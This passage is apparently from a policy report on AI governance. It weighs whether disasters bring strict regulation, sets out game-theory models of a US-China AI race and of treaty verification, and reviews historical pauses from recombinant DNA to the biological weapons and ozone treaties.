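| US Congress | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Modest, but opponents were well organised |

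A clear cause and visible victims do not explain why some shocks led to regulation and others did not. The push for federal gun control after Sandy Hook failed, even though the killing of the children was highly visible and the weapon was known within hours. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX before investigators had established what caused the second crash. Two new aircraft had gone down in similar ways within five months, which made an isolated fault or a pilot's mistake much less plausible than after the first crash.

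Every successful case had a proposal ready before the shock, but so did the unsuccessful case of Sandy Hook. A ready proposal may be necessary, though it is hard to be sure because researchers can usually find an old report that recommended whatever a government later did. The proposal also need not fit the disaster, since after thalidomide, legislators under pressure to act passed the bill they already had.

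As with AI rules, officials clearly acted faster when they could use existing powers. They took only days, even in Germany, where courts later found the legal basis inadequate. But having such powers doesn't explain why some officials used them and others didn't. France could have closed its reactors, and the FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash, but neither did.

Whether a state regulates after a shock seems to depend less on the cost to industry than on whether opponents have allies who can block the decision. Germany's energy companies and Boeing both lost billions, while the smaller American gunmakers had little to fear from Congress. Gun owners had such allies in the US Senate but lost them in New Zealand after the attack. Governments can also reduce opposition through compensation or concessions. New Zealand expected to spend 100 to 200 million New Zealand dollars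 on its gun buy-back, and Congress dropped most of the price controls that the drug industry disliked.

### The shocks that nobody studies

Case studies like these exaggerate how often disasters change policy. A scholar who wants to explain a famous law will trace it to the disaster that preceded it. Someone who started from a list of disasters would find many that led to no new law, but there is seldom much to write about those. Suppose 10 out of 100 disasters lead to strict laws, and historians study those 10 but only two of the other 90. Their readers would find a law after 83% of the disasters, when the true figure is 10%. Sandy Hook is a partial exception because the failure to pass a federal law after it was so surprising that it became famous too.

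Studying only the disasters that led to regulation also distorts historians' explanations of it, because any feature that most disasters share, such as grieving families on television, will appear in almost every case and look like a cause.

Researchers can avoid this by choosing cases by the disaster instead of the response. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) did so for 85 countries in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. For each country, they compared the number of floods, storms and other natural disasters in 2007–2011, and the resulting deaths, people affected and economic losses, with the long-term average. They then checked whether the country had improved its disaster policy by 2011–2015, using governments' scores of their own policies, from 1 to 5, on 22 activities such as early warning and education.

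About three quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but those with more frequent or severe disasters did not improve more and, if anything, improved slightly less. The result held when the researchers allowed for income, the type of disaster and the country's starting score. Behind these averages, similar countries differed widely. Chile and Japan are both rich and had suffered unusually deadly disasters, but Chile reported a large improvement and Japan hardly any.

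This study is good evidence that disasters do not reliably produce better policy, but it has an important weakness. Governments graded themselves, and a flood can reveal that an early-warning system is worse than officials believed. An honest government might then lower its score even while improving the system, so the scores could hide a real response. Storms and floods are also familiar in most countries, whereas the first serious AI disaster would be new. The study gives a reason to doubt that a disaster would bring strict AI rules, but it can't be used to estimate the probability.

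### What carries over to AI

Grounding an aircraft type is a reasonable precedent for withdrawing an AI model after an accident. Regulators stop the use of one product, its users switch to a substitute, and the manufacturer repairs the fault. The US Commerce Department came close to this in June 2026, when its export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models. Such measures are a poor precedent for a moratorium because they leave the company free to develop its next model.

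A moratorium on AI development would stop systems that do not exist yet and so have harmed nobody. Its supporters therefore have to argue from accidents with weaker systems, while its opponents can point to large expected benefits, such as new medicines and economic growth. The cost of closing a reactor is easier to estimate than the loss of these benefits, because the owner knows how much electricity it sells. It is also much harder to say when a halt to AI development should end. Boeing had to correct particular software and show that the aircraft was safe, but researchers have no agreed test that would show a future AI system to be safe, so a government might fear that a temporary halt would become permanent.

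The 1962 drug law comes closer in one respect, because it governs products that companies have not yet invented. Congress also had to weigh the danger of a bad drug against the loss of a good one. It let companies go on developing drugs but required them to prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it, which is a precedent for mandatory testing and licensing. China's suspension of reactor approvals after Fukushima resembles a moratorium more closely, but China kept its existing reactors running and could end the suspension at any time.

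Germany's experience suggests that a government could use a doubtful legal power to buy time. Parliament had made the shutdown of Biblis permanent by the time the courts ruled against it. American officials lifted the controls on Anthropic's models before Congress passed anything to replace them, but lawmakers might have more reason to act in time after a serious accident. Officials would still need a different power to stop training.

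The groundings spread partly because each authority could protect people in its own airspace without waiting for the others. Each grounding also made it harder for the FAA to justify letting the plane fly. Foreign governments could ban an American AI model in a similar way, and might embarrass the US government into acting. But their bans would not stop the developer from training a more dangerous model in the United States.

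## Models of restraint between rival states

A moratorium depends on whether rival states would hold back at the same time. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when they would. Each state's choice depends heavily on how bad its government thinks an AI disaster would be compared with the benefits of winning the AI race.

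### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose the United States and China each choose between holding back and racing. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this model, the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Trust doesn't help, because an American president who was certain that China would hold back would still do better by racing.

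Now suppose both governments believe that a race by either country could cause a disaster that harms both, with an expected loss of 3. Every outcome except mutual restraint then gets worse by 3.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| US races | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

This second game is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Racing against a restrained rival now brings 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so neither government wants to break a pact that it expects the other to keep. But a government that expects the other to race will race too, because mutual racing brings −2 and restraint against a racing rival brings −3. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice, and which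 one results depends heavily on whether the governments trust each other.

The first game turns into the second once the expected loss exceeds 2, the amount a country gains by racing against a restrained rival in the first table. Both governments have to believe in the danger. If American officials think it is imaginary, as President Trump suggested in September 2026, they are still in the first game and will race whatever China does. Chinese officials who fear a disaster would foresee this and race too.

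### How bad would a disaster have to be?

A familiar argument holds that if we don't build advanced AI, a rival will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, explains that this argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a view the post disputes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the argument as a formula, in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under this formula, a country that pauses alone always loses security, because the formula has no term for a disaster. The paper justifies the omission on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and loss of control a later one.

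Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start by assuming, as supporters of a race often do, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that, under these assumptions, a race would be extremely dangerous because it would raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology. They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", essentially a stag hunt.

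Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out where one game becomes the other. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In their model, exactly one of two countries develops it. The winner gets A and the other country gets B. If one country accelerates and the other doesn't, the slower one has a chance x of winning, which is less than half. Acceleration by either country costs both of them c, the expected harm from riskier AI. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

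(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If c is larger than the left-hand side, mutual caution is also stable. For example, if winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2, and the slower country has a 25% chance of winning, then accelerating alone adds 0.25 × 8 = 2 to a country's expected payoff. An expected harm of more than 2 would remove the incentive to accelerate alone.

Mutual acceleration also remains stable in this model, however large c is. A country that slows down alone still suffers the full harm, because the model treats one accelerating country as just as dangerous as two. If a second accelerating country added to the danger, slowing down alone would make more sense.

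Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly whether to accelerate until AGI arrives, earning some return from ordinary AI in the meantime. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the net temptation to accelerate gets one ninth as much weight as the interim returns. At 50%, it gets equal weight. Believing that AGI is near therefore makes a government harder to hold to an agreement if it values the prize more than it fears the harm, but easier if it fears the harm more. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

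*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence. It assumes that a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while one that wins after pausing has none. Suppose the countries are level, the winner takes everything, and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the two values the paper plots. The paper's formulas then imply that each country would keep to a mutual pause if a disaster were at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. For a country to pause even while its rival raced, the disaster would have to be at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between these two values, the countries are in a stag hunt, in which each would pause if the other paused and race if the other raced.

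If the loser kept 30% of the prize, the lower threshold would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8. A promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore help bring about a pause as much as a considerable increase in fear would, provided the rival believed the promise.

The thresholds also change if one country is ahead. If the leader would win 88% of the time at equal speeds, and a disaster is twice as bad as victory is good, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard races, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake. It would join the pause only if it thought a disaster was at least 3.6 times as bad as victory is good. If China is the laggard, a level of fear that would persuade the United States to pause might not be enough to persuade China.

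But the moratorium that Roussel and colleagues model is milder than a real one. When both countries pause in their model, one of them still wins the race safely, so together they lose nothing by pausing. A halt of unknown length would delay the prize and might cancel it, which would raise all of these thresholds. Roussel and colleagues also infer from the summits and safety institutes of 2023 and 2024 that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. Trump's remarks in 2026 suggest that this trend is not reliable.

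### More rivals, more enmity, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model on which much of this work builds. Several teams compete to develop the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability, between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and otherwise causes a disaster.

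A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team succeeds. At the maximum enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In this model a disaster can't be worse than that, but the belief that it would be worse is the main reason restraint is rational in the later models.

Adding more teams usually increases the danger. Suppose that capability ranges from 0 to 2, enmity is at its maximum, and no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Two teams would take every precaution, and the risk of disaster would be zero. With five teams, the risk would be 60%, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so loses less by taking risks. Halving the enmity between the five would reduce the risk to 20%.

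Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising finding is that information can increase risk. With two teams and the same settings, the risk rises from zero to 33% if each team learns its own capability, and to 42% if everyone's capability is public. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. But public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little. Adding teams can also make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and it matters a great deal, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

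In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level only once and can't respond to what others do, so its result isn't necessarily an argument against inspections. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of what is safe, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. "Pacing" here means developing AI no faster than safety research allows.

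If the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high levels pacing still is but universal racing is not. In one example, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If the risk is constant above the safe level, the two cut-offs are disaster rates of 0.5 and 1 per unit of time. They fall to 0.1 and 0.2 if safety research moves at 90% of top speed, because firms then give up little growth by waiting for it. Funding safety research might therefore make restraint easier to agree on as well as making AI safer.

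Pacing is harder when progress is hidden, because a firm whose work stays secret until release can race for a while and build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the companies, like those Amodei proposed, could shorten it. Their model is the better guide to a treaty on this point, because the parties to a treaty could respond to what inspectors found. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but both firms in their model know exactly how much capability is safe, and no government knows that.

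The same three ranges appear in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). If players must be either always safe or always unsafe, mutual safety becomes stable when the risk of disaster reaches 51.5%, and mutual recklessness stops being stable above 92.1%. These figures are high because a disaster wipes out only the reckless player's own winnings. If that player also lost 100 points, slightly less than the 121.6 available from being reckless while the other player is safe, the first threshold would fall to about 28%.

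### How likely must detection be?

A government tempted to cheat on a moratorium has to consider its chances of being caught. Let R be the value of mutual restraint, T the value of cheating without detection, and P the value of cheating and getting caught. If the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth d × P + (1 − d) × T on average. The state does at least as well by complying if:

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

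| Situation | R | T | P | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating brings a modest gain | 3 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| Cheating brings a decisive lead | 3 | 10 | 1 | 78% |
| A decisive lead, with a 20% risk of disaster | 3 | 6 | 1 | 60% |

In the last row, the cheater has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of a disaster worth −10, so T is 8 − 2 = 6. If the cheater put the risk of disaster at 35%, T would fall to 3, and the cheater would have no reason to cheat even if nobody was watching. T depends on the cheater's own estimate of the risk, so an inspector who is terrified of superintelligence still needs a high chance of detecting cheating by a government that isn't.

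Harsher penalties reduce the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. For the decisive lead without a disaster, lowering P from 1 to −4 would reduce the requirement from 78% to 50%. Late detection raises the requirement, because a cheater caught when its project was nearly finished might keep most of what it had gained. With P at 2.5, the requirement would be 93%, and with P at 3, even certain detection would not deter cheating.

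The formula leaves out false alarms, which could destroy an agreement both sides were keeping. It also treats detection as a single event. If a secret project took three years and inspectors had an independent 30% chance of finding it each year, their overall chance of finding it would be 66%. That would be enough for the last row of the table but not the second.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, derive a fuller version of this condition that includes the cost of building the weapon and the chance that the attempt succeeds. They point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. By the same reasoning, a limit on the pace of AI development might need less monitoring than a complete halt, unless self-improving AI could turn a small secret lead into a large one.

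### Inspections that reveal too much

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should usually be able to find an agreement that leaves both better off, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman think the problem is that inspectors checking a state's compliance would also see things it wants to keep secret. They think the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, can't be the whole answer, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

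An agreement is possible only if monitoring can reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating without revealing so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose that inspectors could achieve at most a 70% chance of detecting cheating without exposing dangerous secrets. That would be enough for a government that needed a 60% chance, but not for one that needed 78%. Greater fear of a disaster can therefore make an agreement possible without better inspection methods, if it lowers the chance of detection that a government needs.

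Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's dealings with the United States after the Gulf War, in the arms races between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Even after suspending its weapons programmes, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off is clearly important, but three cases aren't enough to establish how often it was the decisive obstacle.

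For AI, the secrets at risk include model weights, algorithms, military applications and the layout of data centres that an enemy might want to attack. Carlsmith expects that approving further development once it is safe would be much harder to organise than stopping development, because an international body would struggle to evaluate new systems without sharing algorithms among its members. A simple halt might need less disclosure, but governments would be reluctant to accept one with no agreed way out. Carlsmith allows that security may be so poor that rivals steal these secrets anyway, in which case inspections would reveal less that they don't already know.

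A halt to AI development is also harder to agree on than arms control because it would give up the benefits of better AI. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an arms deal would always be possible if inspections revealed no other secrets, because it saves both sides the cost of arming. Halting AI would save money too, but governments would expect to gain overall only if they thought the danger outweighed the lost benefits.

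### Telling military from civilian technology

Nearly all military technology has civilian uses, yet states have limited some of it. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two properties of a technology determine whether states can agree to limit it. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second, called integration, is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspections of a more widely used technology could expose more unrelated secrets.

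| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects: long-range missiles from the 1970s | Agreements with little or no inspection: warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreements with intrusive inspection: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, recent drones |

The same nuclear plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. States have still accepted intrusive inspections, since a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 weapons technologies and found agreements on almost none of those in what they call the "dead zone". They expect AI to end up in this category because its military and civilian systems look alike from outside and it is spreading into so many areas.

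That prediction goes beyond their data, which exclude components such as microprocessors and technologies that only improve other weapons. AI mostly falls into this excluded group. The prediction also concerns limits on military AI, whereas a moratorium on frontier training would cover civilian and military projects alike. Inspectors would therefore not need to know what a model was for. They would need to distinguish a forbidden training run from other computing, which may be easier because large runs need so many chips. But the same data centres serve banks, hospitals and armies, so inspections would still risk exposing other secrets.

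In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military systems recognisable, for instance with distinct hardware or watermarks. This could help states agree on limits on military AI, but it would not stop anyone from training more powerful models.

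### Assumed payoffs and divided governments

All these results depend on payoffs the modellers chose. The value of 10 for a decisive lead, for example, assumes such a lead is possible. James Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that even a country with AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, which would make winning worth much less. In another chapter, Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so they might race for an advantage that doesn't exist.

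The models also treat each state as a single person with fixed aims. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American government faces an election every four years, which can favour decisions that harm the country in the long run. This problem is worse in repeated games, which sustain cooperation only among players who care enough about the future. A president near the end of a term may not care enough, and the next one may value restraint differently, as Trump did when he revoked the reporting duties Biden had imposed.

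Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their companies develop AI. But in September 2026, the American companies wanted to slow down and the president didn't. Within the US government, the Commerce Department had already shut off access to two AI models while Congress was still debating whether anyone should have that power. China's internal divisions are harder to see, so an American negotiator would struggle to know whose preferences the payoff table should represent.

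## Cases of states pausing or banning a technology

Governments and scientists have several times agreed to stop work they were able to do. Biologists paused some genetic engineering in 1974. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, and a 1963 treaty permanently banned tests above ground. Later agreements outlawed biological weapons and the gases that damage the ozone layer, and the United States paused funding for some virus research from 2014 to 2017. The parties in these cases faced real payoffs, whereas those in models of an AI race are guesses, and we know what the parties did in most cases.

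### The recombinant DNA pause

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a virus that carries tumour genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, feared the recombinant DNA might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg held off because he couldn't rule out the danger. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*.

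In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories acknowledged that they were worried about a "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Their request did not affect most biological research, and they called for an international meeting early the next year to review the matter.

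Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause on recombinant DNA experiments, so nobody could have checked that every laboratory complied. Two sources nevertheless call the pause "universally observed": the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Berg and Singer's *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995). Berg and Maxine Singer helped to organise the meeting that ended the pause, so they have some reason to judge it favourably. It is also hard to see how anyone could have known about secret work. Cobb's *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) reports that the Soviet scientists who came to the meeting were involved in a hidden biological weapons programme, though that doesn't show that Soviet laboratories did the forbidden experiments during the pause.

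About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to end the seven-month pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched each type of experiment to one of four levels of containment. The lowest required lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, and the highest required air locks and showers. Some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits.

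The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into guidelines in 1976. For riskier work, researchers had to use a strain of *E. coli* weakened so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its funding. The feared hazards never appeared, and by 1995 most such experiments were unregulated.

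It was an easy case in several ways. The researchers knew each other, depended largely on one funder and had no products to sell. But most participants didn't know that Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique, although both men had signed the letter. Cobb thinks that if this had come out before the meeting, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich. He thinks a technology should be debated before large financial interests form around it, and that it is too late to do this for AI.

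### From a test moratorium to a test ban

Radioactive fallout made nuclear testing a public issue. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected, and its fallout sickened Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests in March 1958, just after finishing a series. The United States and Britain finished their own series and offered to stop for a year from 31 October. After two more Soviet explosions in early November, all three countries stopped. The moratorium rested on separate public statements rather than a signed agreement.

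The three governments meant to replace the moratorium with a treaty. That summer, experts from both sides had agreed that about 170 monitoring posts around the world could detect explosions down to five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Within months, American scientists calculated that a bomb set off in a large underground cavity might appear up to 300 times smaller on a seismograph, so negotiators had to argue about a method of cheating that nobody had tried.

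The limits of the nuclear testing moratorium were also unclear. The Los Alamos weapons laboratory secretly carried out about 35 experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which the US government decided weren't tests. France had not joined the moratorium and exploded its first bomb in February 1960. President Eisenhower had already declared that the United States was free to resume testing, although it would give notice first. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, two days after announcing that it would. It set off more than 50 bombs by early November, including the largest in history, so it must have been preparing for months while its diplomats were still negotiating.

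In March 1962 President Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium on nuclear tests without inspections, but in August 1963 his government signed a test ban that had none. The United States and the Soviet Union had disagreed for years over visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. By the end, the Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets would allow two or three. The treaty avoided the problem by leaving underground tests legal. It banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect without entering Soviet or American territory. Once underground tests were excluded, the final talks took less than two weeks.

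Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War arms agreements were limited to weapons that each side could monitor by itself. They see the same pattern between the world wars, when the most successful agreement covered the building of large warships, which spies could track. Broader limits would have required inspections, which Britain resisted because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses.

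The first three parties to the 1963 treaty have largely complied with it, though some of their underground tests leaked radioactive dust across borders. They gave up little, because they went on to explode well over 1,000 bombs underground. Fallout declined, but the arms race continued. France and China refused to sign and tested in the open air until 1974 and 1980 respectively. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The test ban fits that description because it was harder on newcomers than on the superpowers. A cap on AI training could have a similar result if developers turned to inference.

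### The treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. He gave up little, because the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Britain then proposed a treaty. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the British draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but that American and Soviet negotiators removed both. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

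Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) puts the programme at 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff. Much of it operated through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian business and also made medicines. If ordered to, seven or eight reserve factories could have produced thousands of tons of biological agents within a year.

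The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and broke it at once. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes much of that decision to the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and he seems to have concluded that the leadership would pay to catch up only if he promised weapons. He reportedly said that nobody at the Central Committee would fund ten new drugs, but that one weapon would get full support. Biological weapons were also cheap, and his advice reached generals who already thought that the balance of power favoured the United States.

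Distrust made it worse. The United States destroyed its stocks in front of the press and let a Soviet delegation visit a former weapons site in 1972, but the delegation's leader complained that the tour was superficial. Soviet managers told recruits that they were defending the country against an aggressive American programme. American agencies had used a double agent to tell Moscow that such a programme still existed, though Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, concludes that this deception did not affect the Soviet decision to cheat. Still, the episode gives reason to doubt that a country could start an AI moratorium by stopping first and showing its rival the empty laboratories.

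American intelligence had watched the Soviet programme for decades, as the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* records, but had suspicions rather than proof. When anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after the director of one of its institutes defected in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty came into force. If the workforce had been at its full size throughout, it would have done over 900,000 person-years of work by then. The true figure is lower, since the programme grew over time and most employees knew only a small part of it. A whistleblower would probably come forward much sooner in a democracy, but a treaty that depended on whistleblowers would be far weaker in a closed state.

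Exposure didn't end the cheating either. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close the programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had approved a billion-dollar plan for new agents in 1987, denied that the programme existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and agreed to let foreign inspectors in, but Russian negotiators stalled until the talks collapsed in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

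The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) complains that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations, because officials want to protect the arms control process. It is unfair to say they were loath to call out violations here, since American officials accused Moscow repeatedly, but the claim that they were loath to act is closer to the truth. They wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on nuclear missiles and German reunification, and were reluctant to risk a rupture over biological weapons.

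It is unclear whether inspections would have caught the Soviet Union. Biological weapons plants look like ordinary laboratories and drug factories from the outside and are hard to distinguish from them even on the inside. Many governments therefore think compliance with the convention is impossible to verify. Smithson disagrees, because UN inspectors exposed Iraq's biological programme in the 1990s despite Iraq's great efforts to hide it. But Iraq had just lost a war and had to accept inspections on terms that no great power would. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, partly to protect the secrets of its drug companies and its defensive research.

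### The ozone treaty and the illegal gas

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol. At first it only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, but the parties tightened it as the science and the substitutes improved, and rich countries had stopped nearly all production by 1996.

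The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that didn't join by restricting trade with them. Members had to stop buying CFCs from those countries, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them as well. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay the additional cost of switching away from CFCs. The fund has since received more than $4 billion. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries had agreed to the fund, and every other country eventually joined too.

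Members report their own production and trade each year. When Russia and several of its neighbours admitted that they would miss the 1996 deadline, the other members let them stay in the treaty on a new schedule, restricted their exports and helped arrange money to close their CFC factories. Russia stopped making CFCs in 2000.

A better test of compliance came with CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, which countries had reported producing in no significant quantity since 2010. In 2018, American scientists found that its concentration in the air was falling only about half as fast as before, and that emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012. Campaigners sent investigators to Chinese foam makers, several of whom openly said they used the gas because it was cheap. Measurements in South Korea and Japan then traced 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces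 of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected factories and shut down illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions from the region had returned to their earlier level.

Discovering the CFC-11 breach took about five years and correcting it took roughly one more, far less time than in the Soviet case. The Soviet state itself cheated, whereas the Chinese violators seem to have been small firms that their government had little reason to protect. CFC-11 also drifts across borders, where foreign scientists can measure it without anyone's permission. Even so, scientists were lucky to have monitoring stations downwind of Shandong. Few stations cover South America, Africa or India, and scientists never located the source of the rest of the increase in emissions.

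Compliance with the Montreal Protocol, which phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, can be checked partly by measuring those chemicals in the air, but secret AI training releases nothing comparable. The protocol's trade restrictions and payments may be easier to copy, since members of an AI agreement could refuse to sell chips to outsiders and pay states that joined.

### The American pause on gain-of-function research

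In this debate, gain-of-function research means experiments that could make a virus deadlier or easier to catch. In 2011 two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers voluntarily suspended such work for 60 days, and the pause ended up lasting a year. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. On 17 October the White House announced that it would not fund new projects expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It asked researchers who already had federal funding, or were funded elsewhere, to stop such work voluntarily.

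The pause affected 21 projects at the NIH, which later exempted ten of them, including some that helped develop animal models for MERS. The rest stayed paused while consultants analyzed the risks and benefits and an advisory board debated their analysis. The government lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after 38 months, and replaced it with a special review for the riskiest proposals.

Compliance was easy to check because the government was mostly controlling its own grants, but it was harder to decide which research the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH asked whether bat coronavirus experiments it was funding in Wuhan fell under the pause, and concluded that they didn't. Critics have attacked that decision since the Covid-19 pandemic, the cause of which is still disputed. The pause did not bind other countries or privately funded laboratories. President Trump ordered a new and broader suspension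 in May 2025, which suggests that the first had left much of the dispute over this research unresolved.

The pause is an imperfect precedent for AI because the American government could stop this research by withholding money, whereas private investors and customers pay for frontier AI.

### Regimes that do inspect

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 with its own inspectorate. Inspectors watched governments destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, and the United States was the last to finish, in 2023. They also visit civilian chemical plants. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none ever has, perhaps because a failed search would embarrass the accuser and invite a demand in return. The inspectors were much better at checking declared stocks than at finding hidden ones. Syria joined in 2013, gave up most of its stocks and used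 sarin again in 2017.

Before the Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked Iraq's declared uranium but missed the bomb programme that scientists were pursuing in other buildings, some of them on the same site. The agency has since gained wider rights of access in countries that agree to them. In 1992 it found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had detected the problem, but other governments weren't prepared to do what was needed to stop the programme.

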